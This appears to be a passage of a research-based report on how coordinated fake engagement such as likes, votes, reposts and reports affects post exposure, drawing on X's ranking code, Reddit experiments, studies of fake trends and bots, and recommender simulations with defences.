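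Authors keep posting under the same name, so the model has longer to learn about an author than about any single post. The 200 likes might therefore help Maria's post about the bypass less than whatever she posts next week, and an investigator who looked only at the first post would miss the later effect. This is inferred from the design and has not been measured. The published code does not show whether X removes suspicious likes before training, or whether the model learns fast enough for them to matter while the post is still fresh.

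X's code does use counts, but it takes some care to tell what they do. One older service counted how many of the accounts a viewer followed had liked posts by a particular author. The 2025 code fetched one of its SimClusters similarity scores only if a post had at least nine likes. At that step, nine fake likes could have made a difference to a new post, but more would have added nothing.

The ranker's inputs, as listed in *Phoenix*, are the viewer, the viewer's past actions, the post, its author and the part of X where the post appears. The list does not include like counts, and X says it has eliminated every hand-designed feature from the system. The May 2026 release does include software that attaches engagement counts to candidate posts, but the counts may serve a purpose other than ranking, such as display or filtering.

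In the August version, fake followers or views can even hurt the person they were meant to help. X sometimes lifts a little-seen post to around 15th place in the feed, but only if the post has had fewer than 1,000 impressions (X's term for displays) and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. If Maria qualified, a batch of fake followers or views could push her over one of these limits. An optional version of this step, off by default, chooses among such posts by estimating the share of viewers who like them, which would give added likes a more direct role.

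A like from Ruth's account goes straight into the history that Phoenix uses to predict what she will do, whether she or her AI assistant gave it. Two hundred assistants acting for 200 residents could therefore directly change the feeds of all those residents, while the same number of automated accounts with invented owners would directly change only their own feeds.

Social proof can affect the ranking in the same way. If the visible count of 214 leads Ruth to add her own like, the ranker can learn from her like even though it never used the count itself.

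Reports raise the same problem as likes. If the 200 accounts reported Tom's post, X's formula wouldn't subtract 200 reports from the post's score, because it uses the predicted chance that Ruth would report it. But the reports might still affect training or lead moderators to act. X also applies 26 more visibility checks to posts from people the viewer doesn't follow. If the reports led X to label Tom's post as spam, people who don't follow him might stop seeing it while his followers still did, so Tom might not find out by asking friends who follow him.

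This code is consistent with Menczer's account of bots using fake engagement to get their posts shown more widely on X, but it links likes to exposure much less directly than a simple count would. Measuring the strength of that link requires experiments on the live platform, because the code doesn't reveal it.

### Pages that count votes directly

Trend lists and vote-sorted pages are simpler because they rank by users' combined activity. Added engagement can affect the ranking without first changing a prediction about each viewer.

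A trend list typically shows topics that are suddenly more popular than usual. A simplified version might divide a hashtag's posts in the past hour by its usual hourly number. If a hashtag about the bypass usually gets 10 posts an hour and 200 automated accounts each post it once, the ratio jumps from 1 to 21. Two hundred likes on an existing post would leave the ratio at 1, because this list counts only posts. Platforms rarely publish their real formulas, which may count the number of different accounts posting instead of the number of posts, give less weight to suspicious accounts, or tailor the list to each viewer.

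Reddit provides a real example of vote sorting. It used to publish its code, including the formula for its "hot" page. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, this was

hot = log₁₀(net votes) + t / 45,000

where net votes are upvotes minus downvotes and *t* is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date in 2005. A newer post has a larger *t* and so starts with a higher score.

The logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 100 is 2, so going from 10 to 100 net votes adds one point. Being 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) newer also adds one point. A post with 100 net votes therefore ranked the same as one that had 10 and went up 12.5 hours later. Going from 100 to 1,000 offset another 12.5 hours, but took 900 more votes instead of 90.

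If Maria had posted on that version of Reddit and had 14 net votes, another 200 would have been worth 14.8 hours:

12.5 × (log₁₀ 214 − log₁₀ 14) = 14.8

If the post had already had 2,000 net votes, the same 200 would have been worth only about 31 minutes. This assumes that Reddit accepted all the votes, though it tried to reject fake ones. It also doesn't measure how many more people would see the post, which depends on how busy the page is and how close to the top the post gets.

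This formula can't be used to work out what votes do on Reddit today, because Reddit stopped publishing its main code in 2017 and has since changed its feeds. But it makes a useful contrast with X. On the old "hot" page, an accepted vote from an account in another country counted as much as one from Ruth, and the calculation used the same number for everybody.

### What an outsider could check

X's *Engagement API* gives developers a public post's total likes, reposts, replies and video views. Recording these totals at intervals shows when a burst of engagement arrived, but not whether it changed anyone's feed. Anyone who tests for a change by refreshing a feed has to wait, because X can reuse a set of scored posts for up to three minutes.

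Hutchinson reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) that the August release also gave users a way to check their own content for restrictions. Through a settings page called "Under the Hood", people who have posted at least 10 times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has put labels on their account or posts.

An outsider needs the platform's cooperation or a legal right to get training data and display records. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms to study risks to society. Getting the data isn't always easy. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

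| Signal | Where it can enter | Evidence an outsider could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Like from a stranger | Training of X's ranker; in the 2025 code, also learned similarity and the nine-like threshold | Like totals saved at intervals; training data only through a legal request or X's cooperation |
| Like from the viewer's own account, including one given by an assistant | The history that the ranker uses for that viewer | The viewer's own records; results from the released ranker with and without the like |
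| Repost | Candidates for followers of the account that reposted; training | Repost totals; who reposted and who follows them, where visible |
| Follow | Candidates from the followed account; in the 2025 code, reputation; in August 2026, the 1,000-follower limit | Follower counts saved at intervals |
| View | The 1,000-impression limit in August 2026; training, if X uses the view as an example | Public view counts; records of who saw the post only through a legal request or X's cooperation |
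| Report | Possibly training and moderation | Labels in the author's "Under the Hood" file, which don't prove that reports caused them |
| Hashtag post | The count behind a trend list | Saved copies of the list; public posts using the hashtag |
| Vote on a vote-sorted page | The post's score, directly | Votes, age and position saved at intervals; the formula, if the site publishes it |

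## Measuring the effect of added engagement on real platforms

X's published code shows where likes can enter its ranking, but not how many more people see a post because of them. Measuring that requires comparing a boosted post with an estimate of how it would have done without the boost. Researchers have run experiments on this kind of feedback since at least 1996, when Hanson and Putler raised software download counts at random and found that people then preferred the programs with the largest increases. Most of the experiments were on sites that treat every user's vote alike. Evidence from personalised feeds is newer and weaker, and much of it comes from studying manipulation after it happened.

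### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Suppose some automated accounts start liking a group of posts that average 1,000 views each, and a day later the posts average 3,000. It would be wrong to credit the likes with all 2,000 extra views. Posts gain views anyway, and an operator who wants good results may pick posts that are already rising. The investigator therefore needs comparison posts that looked the same when the likes began but got no added engagement. If those went from 1,000 views to 2,200, then

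estimated lift = (3,000 − 1,000) − (2,200 − 1,000) = 800 views.

If the automated accounts produced 200 of the 3,000 views, the exposure lift among uninvolved people falls to 600 views, or 27% of the 2,200 views the posts would otherwise have had.

Choosing the comparison posts is the hard part. One post can collect 1,000 views over a week and another can collect them in an hour, so the investigator has to match posts on how quickly they are gaining views as well as how many they have, and preferably on the author's audience, the subject and the time of day. Even that may not be enough. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that early popularity alone doesn't predict how far a post will spread, because it also matters how widely the first people to share it are scattered across communities. The investigator also can't match on something only the operator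 knows, such as the client's plan to mention the post on television that evening.

The matching should also use only information from before the boost. If the investigator matches on views an hour after the likes arrived, and the likes had already brought in 300 views, the comparison posts will be ones that reached the same view count without added likes, so the estimate will be too low.

An average effect over many posts is also much more reliable than an estimate for one. Suppose Maria's post about the bypass went from 1,000 views to 3,000 after its likes, while five comparison posts ended the day with 1,300, 1,500, 1,900, 2,300 and 4,000. Their average is 2,200, which again gives a lift of 800. But one of the five passed 3,000 without any boost, so Maria's might have done so too. A good check is to run the same calculation on posts that nobody boosted. If it often gives a lift of 800 for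 those posts, the 800 for Maria's is weak evidence that the likes had an effect.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which posts get the boost, so operators can't choose posts that would have done well anyway. But posts still compete for views, which can inflate the measured effect. Suppose Maria's and Tom's posts would each have had 1,000 views, and boosting Maria's moves 100 views to it from Tom's. She ends up with 1,100 and he with 900, a gap of 200, which is twice what she gained. To avoid this, researchers can boost only a few posts among a great many, or run the experiment in separate communities that don't share a feed.

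A rise in likes from real people might mean that more of them saw the post, or that the same number saw it and a high like count made them more willing to like it. Views are a better measure, but they don't show why a post reached people. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded posts' public play counts every hour and divided them by the author's follower count. As the study acknowledges, this ratio reflects both how the platform ranked the posts and how the audience behaved, and only the platform's own logs could separate the two.

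Researchers can still estimate missing or extra views from outside a platform if they have good records of views over time. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated how many views misleading posts lost after X attached corrections to them. It compared each corrected post with a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of other posts chosen to match its earlier history. The corrections cut average views from an expected 2.89 million to 2.73 million, a loss of about 160,000 (95% confidence interval roughly 104,000 to 215,000). The same method could estimate how many views a batch of fake likes added, if someone had recorded the view counts before the likes arrived.

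### Songs with visible download counts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known early experiment. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

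The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same songs compete eight times. A download in one world had no effect on the others, which also avoided the problem of comparison posts losing out to boosted ones.

In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. Popularity couldn't improve a song's position, so only social proof could make successful songs more successful. Social proof had this effect in all eight worlds, where downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the group that saw no counts. The second version listed the songs in a column with the most downloaded at the top, so ranking and social proof could both affect downloads. Downloads became even more concentrated, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed.

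Ranking may not explain all of the difference between the two versions, because the researchers also replaced the grid with a column, which could have made people pay more attention to the top few songs. Quality mattered in both versions, since the songs that people preferred without seeing any counts rarely did badly and the least liked rarely did well.

The download counts in this experiment were real. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants an inverted chart that made the least popular songs look the most popular. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

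### One vote, chosen at random

Later experiments used working websites. In 2013, *Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, reported an experiment on a news site that the researchers could not name. Each comment randomly received an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

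*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), published in *Science*, reports that an added up-vote made later ratings 32% more likely to be positive and raised comments' final scores by 25%. Added down-votes had little overall effect because some readers also voted down, while others voted up to correct the score.

Ranking is unlikely to explain the effect because, as Glenski and Weninger point out in a later study, the site listed comments by how recent they were, so a vote could not move a comment up the page. The remaining explanation is social proof. Taylor adds that the treatments drew some extra attention and voting, but that people also became more favourable, since the proportion of up-votes rose within groups of similar users.

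Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reports about 308,000 later ratings, or roughly three per comment, so the 25% gain probably averaged less than one vote per comment.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) report a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes did affect the order. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software gave new posts one up-vote, one down-vote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. It did the same for new comments on rising posts. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote.

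| Type of item | Number | Effect of one up-vote on average score | Effect of one down-vote on average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Comments | 96,486 | No significant change | −37.4% |

An up-vote also made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, far above the 500 that Glenski and Weninger took as a rough sign of reaching the front page. But at least half of posts finished with a score of 2 or less, with or without the extra vote, and the effect was largest among posts that were already doing well. One vote had no visible effect on most posts and may have helped a few a great deal, so the average of 11% describes hardly any actual post.

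Ranking and social proof could both explain the gain, because an up-vote raised a post's position and its displayed score together. Glenski and Weninger are confident that most of the gain came from position. This is plausible, but they had no view counts to test it.

The down-votes offer some indirect support. On the site that sorted by date, readers who disagreed with an unfair down-vote could still find the comment and correct its score. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so one down-vote could hide a comment in a busy discussion, leaving fewer people to correct its score. The two sites differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove the point. But it suggests that 200 false reports may hurt Tom more than 200 likes for Maria would.

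*Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) extended this line of work from single votes to boosted scores, and to political as well as apolitical threads. As in the earlier work, a higher score could bring a thread more readers because the thread ranks higher on the page, because readers see the higher number beside it, or both. Experimenters who boost scores on a vote-sorted page cannot separate these two effects unless they hide the score from some readers or hold the thread's position fixed.

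### Does more help have more effect?

Someone who buys 10,000 likes presumably hopes they will do much more than 100 would. Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues ran four experiments, published in 2014, on how success builds on itself. The table uses figures from University College London's press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

| Site | What the researchers gave at random | What they looked for afterwards | Without help | With help |
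|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | At least one more donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | "Very helpful" ratings from others | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award for a productive editor | At least one more award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

Social proof could have contributed to all four results, but each has other possible explanations. A Kickstarter donation also brings a project closer to its target, which gives people a reason to donate regardless of what others think. Any site that sorts projects, reviews or petitions by support may have shown the ones given extra support to more people. Ranking is a less likely explanation on Wikipedia, where awards appear on editors' own pages, but an award might encourage an editor to do more work that earns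 another award.

In a further Kickstarter test (quoted in Healy, 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*), the researchers gave projects nothing, 1% of their goal from one donor, or 4% from four donors. Other donors then gave to 32%, 74% and 87% of these projects, respectively. The first donor made a large difference. The gap between one donor and four was not statistically significant, which could mean that the extra donors did little or that the sample was too small to tell.

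The petition result was the weakest of the original four. Petitions with 12 added signatures averaged 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the rest, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.079). So van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better design in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They wrote 400 very similar petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who agreed with it.

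This design separates the two routes unusually well. Every petition had the five signatures it needed to appear in the list of recent petitions, and none had enough to reach the popular list or the homepage. The added signatures therefore couldn't give a petition a better position, so nearly all of their effect had to come from people seeing the signature count.

Petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. (These averages leave out people who signed more than one of the petitions. With them included, the averages were 4.13 and 4.49, and the trend was not significant.) The difference between 0.47 and 0.81 is about a third of a signature per petition, though an operator could advertise it as a 72% increase. Van de Rijt and colleagues calculate that it takes about 150 added signatures to produce one real one.

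Liking a post takes less effort than giving a signature, so people may be easier to sway into doing it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that 200 fake likes would move many people in the town through social proof alone. The researchers note that the effect could be much larger where popular items are also shown to more people, or where people see their friends' names among the supporters.

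### Live experiments from 2025 and 2026

The studies discussed so far describe websites as they were a decade or more ago. Recent experiments on live platforms are fewer and test somewhat different things.

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users between April 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users to receive one of eight kinds of award or none. The award came from either an account that looked like a person's or an obvious bot. Each award came with a private message that praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the award was a lottery prize.

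None of the eight significantly increased how much people wrote in the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to reduce it, but the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons, so this may be due to chance. More recipients wrote back when the award seemed to come from a person.

This result need not contradict the Wikipedia result, because the experiments measured different outcomes. Van de Rijt's team tracked whether other people gave more awards, while Oda and colleagues looked at what recipients wrote next and how others responded to it. Oda's team didn't measure whether the award brought more readers to the post that received it, so we can infer little about exposure lift from their result. It does make one indirect effect look less likely, which is that Maria would post much more about the bypass because her first post seemed popular.

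*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used paid Facebook campaigns to show the same posts with either supportive or opposing comments. Posts with opposing comments got significantly more interactions and link clicks. Because comments contain arguments, the experiment doesn't test the effect of engagement signals alone, but it does show that more engagement doesn't necessarily mean more approval.

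Position is easier to study than exposure. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), researchers showed 585 participants screenshots of Reddit's r/popular page, moving the same posts to different places in the list and showing or hiding vote and comment counts. This separates ranking from social proof more cleanly than the 2006 music experiment did, because researchers can change either one while keeping the rest of the page the same. However, participants were looking at pictures of a feed, not using their own.

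*Paper Skygest* (2026) found that users of a Bluesky feed for academic papers were much more likely to like or repost items near the top. The analysis covered 5,201 likes and 1,046 reposts made within 30 seconds of opening the feed. Posts at the top may have differed from those lower down, so position may not explain the whole pattern. But the effect is in the expected direction, and it means that even a small improvement in rank can bring in real likes, which also count as engagement.

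None of these experiments directly tested the effect of the 200 likes, which would mean adding likes to randomly chosen posts in a personalised feed and counting how many more uninvolved people saw them.

### What happened after real manipulation

Without such an experiment, researchers have to study past manipulation. Trend lists are the easiest case. In a 2021 study of Twitter, Elmas and colleagues described operators who made many accounts post the same phrase at once and then delete the posts, while the phrase stayed on the trends list. The researchers found more than 19,000 fake trends, promoted by over 108,000 accounts, and calculated that fake trends made up at least 20% of the global top ten.

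We can be fairly confident that the accounts caused these trends. If hardly anyone else was using a phrase, its estimated popularity without them is close to zero. Because the posts were deleted, the phrase could influence people mostly through its place on the trending list. But a phrase on the list isn't necessarily read. Toya and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schlessinger and colleagues, which found that trending causes a modest increase in the number of posts about a topic.

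Stars are a similar signal on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users give them to projects they like or want to find again. Hao He and colleagues searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for suspicious starring patterns. Most of the fake stars they found promoted short-lived projects that contained malware or phishing. When projects seemed to have bought stars to grow, the fake stars attracted some real ones for less than two months. After that, projects with fake stars did worse than would otherwise be expected.

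Ranking and social proof could both explain the early gain, since stars can help a project onto GitHub's lists of popular work and also impress people who visit its page. The later loss is harder to interpret, because visitors might have noticed the fake stars, or the projects that bought them might have been worse than they looked and would have lost popularity anyway. Real stars are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because many people who see a project never star it.

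The most detailed recent study, by Toya and colleagues, looked at accounts on X that removed a repost and then made it again, which can put the same post back in front of their followers. The data covered about 4.43 billion reposts, from April 2025 to March 2026, of Japanese-language posts that had drawn at least 1,000 reactions. The practice was rare, but nearly 900,000 posts were each reposted three or more times by at least one account.

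To estimate the effect, the researchers paired each repeatedly reposted post with one that had not been repeatedly reposted. Both posts had started in the same month and at the same hour, and had grown to a similar size along a similar curve. The researchers then compared how many new people reacted to each post over the rest of the week. Growth depended more on the reach of the account repeating the reposts than on the number of repeats. They estimated that reach from how many people usually reacted after the account's ordinary reposts. They conclude that the repeated reposts mostly reached an existing audience at different times and reinforced posts that were already growing.

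This fits X's published code, in which a repost helps mainly if the account has real followers.

But the design could miss some of the effect. Toya and colleagues matched posts on their size at the end of the period in which they counted repeats, so a post boosted during that period was compared with posts that had grown just as large. Their data also leave out posts with fewer than 1,000 reactions. If repeated reposting lifts some posts from 300 reactions to 1,200, the data include those posts but not the many that it failed to lift to 1,000. They also counted the people who reacted to a post, not the people who saw it.

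Whole campaigns vary in influence at least as much as single posts. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much coordinated accounts contributed to the spread of posts. The accounts had limited influence in the data from the United Kingdom, but in the retweet networks of other campaigns, several operations had at least as much influence as groups of the most central accounts. A single figure for the effect of coordinated engagement would therefore be misleading. These methods also start from records of sharing, so they measure how posts spread between accounts, not how often the ranker displayed them.

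The largest figure comes from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. *MoltGraph* (2026) matched posts that had coordinated activity with others from the same part of the forum at about the same time, and reports a difference as large as 506.35%. Part of such a difference may be circular, because the study measures early engagement as the number of comments and upvotes in the first five days, which as defined would include those from the coordinated accounts. If 50 coordinated agents upvote a post that would have had 10 upvotes, their upvotes alone raise its engagement by 500%. The study's measure of exposure is less open to this objection, though agents may still have coordinated around posts that would have done well anyway.

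### Bots, low-credibility articles and a disputed classifier

Many researchers have studied what bots do without investigating who ran them. In the most influential of these studies, Shao and colleagues (2018) analysed 14 million tweets that linked to 400,000 articles, over ten months in 2016 and 2017. Accounts that were probably bots shared a disproportionate number of the links to low-credibility sources, and they were especially active just after an article appeared. Real people then reshared these posts.

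The timing suggests that the bots may have helped articles spread, because early shares could have made an article look popular and put it in front of people who would pass it on. But it doesn't show how much exposure the bots added. They may have favoured articles or sources that were likely to spread anyway, and we can't observe how far the same articles would have spread in 2016 without them.

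The bigger dispute is whether the accounts were bots at all. Shao and colleagues relied on Botometer, a program that scores how much an account resembles known bots. Researchers choose a cut-off score and treat every account above it as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the program on accounts whose nature was already known, including politicians and self-declared bots. It mistook many people for bots and many bots for people. Scores were less reliable for accounts that didn't post in English, and they changed over time, so the same account could be classified differently from one month to the next.

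Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when bots are rare. If 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 450 bots and 475 people. More than half of the flagged accounts will therefore belong to people.

This research can still be sound with some wrong labels if the errors are random. Random errors blur the difference between bots and people, so a difference that still shows up is probably real. But the errors may not be random. Somebody who shares political links all day, rarely writes anything original and uses a cartoon as a profile picture looks rather like a bot. If such people also share more low-credibility articles, the classifier will wrongly attribute their shares to bots.

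Giving a bot classifier more of an account's posts helps to some extent. In *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, Ng (2026) looked at how often accounts' labels switch between "bot" and "not bot" as the classifier is given more of their posts. The switching peaked at around 20 tweets and then declined, and Ng takes 20 tweets as a reasonable minimum. This is little use for classifying the accounts that liked Maria's post, because they may never have written any posts.

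Investigators can estimate exposure lift without knowing whether each account is a bot. They need to know which engagement somebody added and how much exposure the post would have had without it. If a firm paid 200 people to like Maria's post, a perfect bot detector would flag none of them, but the lift would be the same as if 200 bots had liked it.

### What carries over to a personalised feed

The results about social proof should carry over to other platforms best, because they depend on people seeing a number and not on how a ranker works. They should apply on X or Facebook wherever counts are visible. The size of the effect probably varies a lot, though, since a stranger's vote on a comment and a signature on a petition produced very different responses.

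The Reddit results are much harder to transfer to X, because X's ranker has no vote total that likes add to. Multiplying Glenski and Weninger's 11% per vote by 200 would therefore not give a reliable estimate. Their finding that a vote in the first minute mattered little more to a post than one an hour later also may not hold in a system that retrains continuously.

Personalised rankers can also make effects last longer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform where people see about 400 videos a day. The campaign altered at most one of those daily recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% during the campaign week, and use at night rose by nearly 15%. People remained more engaged for several weeks, partly because the recommender adapted to the change.

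The platform made that change itself, so the result doesn't show that outsiders could do the same with fake likes. But it does affect how investigators should measure the effect of fake likes. A study that follows only the boosted post for four days, as the Reddit experiment did, could miss a lift in the author's next ten posts. Comparison posts are also less reliable, because the same model ranks them and may have learned from the fake likes. If the model learned that people in the town enjoy arguments about hospitals, it may also have raised posts by other supporters of the bypass, which would make the lift for Maria's look smaller than it was.

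A platform could avoid much of this difficulty. It has the display records, and it could train one copy of its ranker with the suspected likes and one without, then compare where each copy would place Maria's and Tom's posts in the feeds of people in the town.

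## Testing the effect in simulated feeds

In a simulation, researchers can run a feed with coordinated accounts, run it again without them, and compare what the simulated users saw. The second run measures how much exposure a post would have had anyway. This is hard to estimate on a live platform, because nobody can take back the 200 likes on Maria's post and show the town the same feed again.

Outsiders also simulate feeds because they have few alternatives. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) notes that no testbed lets researchers systematically change both the structure and the algorithm of a real platform. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) note in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* that experiments on live platforms are expensive and raise ethical problems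 because they may expose real people to harmful posts. The drawback of simulations is that somebody has to decide how the invented users behave.

### Running the same feed twice

*CoSimRec* comes closest to measuring exposure lift, because it records what the ranker shows to users who have nothing to do with the campaign. It starts from public records of real behaviour: clicks on news stories (a dataset called MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and the number of times people played each artist (LastFM). The researchers then add "target" items for the coordinated accounts to promote. In the main experiments of the current version, from July 2026, each run has 200 agents, 1,000 items including 40 targets, and 30 steps. The same things happen at every step:

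1. The coordinated accounts interact with the target items.
2. The software adds these interactions to the record that the ranker uses.
3. The ranker gives each uninvolved user a list of ten items.
4. The software decides by chance whether each user clicks, likes, comments on or shares each item. The odds depend on such things as the item's quality, its popularity and how well it fits the user's interests.
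5. The software adds these responses to the record, and the next step begins.

A target that gets into a few lists early on can therefore attract clicks from uninvolved users, which help it into more lists later.

For comparison, the researchers repeated each run without the coordinated interactions. They kept the same users, items and random seed (the number that determines a simulation's chance events). They also left the 40 targets in, so the difference can't come from just having 40 extra items to recommend. They ran ten such pairs for each combination of data, ranker and type of coordination.

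### Counting the places a campaign takes

The study's main measure is the *algorithmic penetration rate*, or APR:

APR = places taken by target items in uninvolved users' lists ÷ all places in those lists

Suppose the lists have 1,000 places in total. Without coordination, target items fill 40 of them, for an APR of 0.04. With coordination, they fill 180, for an APR of 0.18. The lift is the difference, 0.14.

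The targets went from 40 places to 180. That is a 350% increase in their own exposure, but 14 more places in every hundred across the lists, so it matters a great deal which figure is quoted. Because the lists have a fixed length, other items lost the same 140 places. In the town debating the bypass, Tom's post might have been one of the items displaced.

The researchers also divide the extra places by the number of coordinated interactions. If 70 interactions gained the 140 places, the average is two places per interaction. This makes campaigns of different sizes easier to compare, although it assumes that every interaction takes the same effort.

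A separate "behaviour APR" measures the target items' share of engagement from uninvolved users, with comments counted double and shares triple. It is less reliable than the share of places because it depends directly on the odds the researchers chose for step 4. The ranker builds each list before anyone responds to it, so the assumed responses can affect exposure only through later lists.

### The ranker makes the difference

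The researchers tested the same coordinated activity on three simple rankers. One picks items at random. The "popularity" ranker favours items with the most interactions. The "feedback" ranker also takes into account how well an item fits the user, how new it is, how good it is and what similar users did.

| APR lift | Random | Popularity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | About 0 | 0.470 | 0.394 |
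| MovieLens | About 0 | 0.141 | 0.156 |

The random ranker is a useful check. It ignores engagement, so a large lift there would have pointed to a fault in the measurement.

On LastFM, the campaign took nearly half of the places in uninvolved users' lists. On MovieLens, it took about as many as in the worked example. The effect was much smaller on MIND, a news dataset, with lifts of 0.025 and 0.031 in an earlier version of the study. *CoSimRec* did not test why, but it plausibly suggests that people replay the same artists, which lets popularity build up, while news goes stale quickly.

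Personalisation did not reliably protect users either. The earlier version included two standard recommenders that, like X's Phoenix, learn lists of numbers to represent people and items. Coordinated activity barely affected either recommender on MIND and MovieLens. On LastFM, one had a lift of 0.259 and the other 0.015, even though both learned from the same coordinated activity. They differ mainly in how they weigh what a user did against what the user didn't do. An investigator who knows only that a platform uses a "personalised" ranker can't tell which result to expect.

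All these figures come from a concentrated campaign, in which the accounts made 1,120 interactions with shared targets in narrow windows of time. A looser campaign, which scattered its interactions across accounts and time, gained less exposure. But it also made only 552 interactions, so the comparison doesn't show that acting together is what works. The difference could be due to volume, timing or both. Separating the two would require a run with 1,120 scattered interactions or 552 concentrated ones.

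### Fake profiles in older research

Long before AI agents became a concern, researchers were testing how fake profiles could manipulate recommenders, mostly those for films or products. They call this kind of manipulation *shilling*. A typical study adds fake profiles to the data, retrains the recommender and checks whether a chosen item ranks higher.

*CoSimRec* includes a test of this kind on LightGCN, a recommender that learns from a graph linking users to the items they have interacted with. In the test, fake profiles interacted with one obscure film and some popular ones.

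| Fake profiles added | Places the film rose | How often it reached the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,253 | 0% |
| 10% | 1,375 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 1,418 | 97% |

With 5% fake profiles, the film climbed 1,253 places but still reached nobody's top 20, so no user would have noticed anything. The last 43 places mattered far more than this climb, yet the climb alone would have counted as a success in a study that reported only the change in rank.

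The recommender also predicted real users' tastes about as well with 20% fake profiles as with none, so a platform that monitored only recommendation accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

The researchers then tested LightGCN in the full loop, using a larger MovieLens dataset and promoting nine different films, one at a time. The lift was essentially zero until fake profiles reached 15%, and no more than about 0.002 on average at 20%. It jumped to about 0.035 at 25% and was slightly lower at 30%. The film's initial popularity made almost no difference.

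The lift of 0.035 is not comparable to the LastFM campaign's 0.470, because that campaign promoted 40 items and this one promoted a single film, which can take only one place in each list. If the lists had ten places, the film's share could never exceed 0.1, and a lift of 0.035 would put it in about a third of all lists.

These results also don't establish 25% as a general threshold. The researchers ran each case only five times, with one kind of fake profile and one retraining schedule, and present the result as a first screening. In the first test, 20% was nearly always enough, but in the second it hardly ever was. The tests used different datasets, so the feedback loop may not explain the difference.

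The clearest result is that profiles that interacted only with the promoted film did little or nothing to promote it. They didn't get it into any more top-20 lists in the first test, and they had almost no effect in the second at any level up to 30%. Nothing in the first test's graph linked these profiles to real users, so their preferences couldn't affect anyone else's recommendations. That may not explain the second result, because real users could already have rated the nine films. Both results fit the suspicion that 200 accounts resembling nobody in the town would do little for Maria on a personalised feed. They would probably also be too few. If 5,000 people in the town used the platform, 200 accounts would amount to 4%, below the lowest level in either test.

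Recent work has extended these attacks to recommenders in which language-model agents represent the users and the items. Attacks developed for other systems of cooperating agents transferred only partly, and their effects did not grow steadily over time.

### Rankers that resist coordination

A simulation can also test defences before anyone tries them on real people. An earlier version of *CoSimRec* reports how much each change to the ranker reduced the target items' share of places. The figures are averages over six cases, one for each pairing of the three datasets with the popularity and feedback rankers.

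| Change to the ranker | Average reduction in target items' share |
|---|---|
| Lower items whose interactions arrive in sync | 71% |
| Lower items that are already popular | 30% |
| Lower items whose content is similar | −13% |
| Make each list more varied | −26% |
| Lower items with poor credibility | 78% |
| All of these together | 85% |

A negative figure means the target items gained places. Adding variety to a list may not counter the manipulation, because it can remove a target's competitors without changing the target's own score.

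The two best results are unrealistic because the credibility score came from the simulation's own record of which items were targets, which no real platform has. The penalty for synchronised activity is more practical, since a platform can see when interactions arrive. But the simulation measured synchronisation without error and tested the penalty against a campaign that concentrated its activity in time. The penalty could work less well against a campaign with different timing. On a real platform, it might also penalise a post that many people liked at once because the council had just announced its vote.

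The averages also obscure the most worrying case. Coordination gained the most exposure on LastFM with the popularity ranker, and none of the changes reduced the targets' share there by more than about 27%.

A defence can make the feed worse for everyone. *CoSimRec* measures this by the fall in click rate. It describes the average change from the synchronisation penalty as small, but gives no figures. Even precise figures would be weak evidence, because the clicks come from the same assumed behaviour as the other responses.

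### When posts spread through followers

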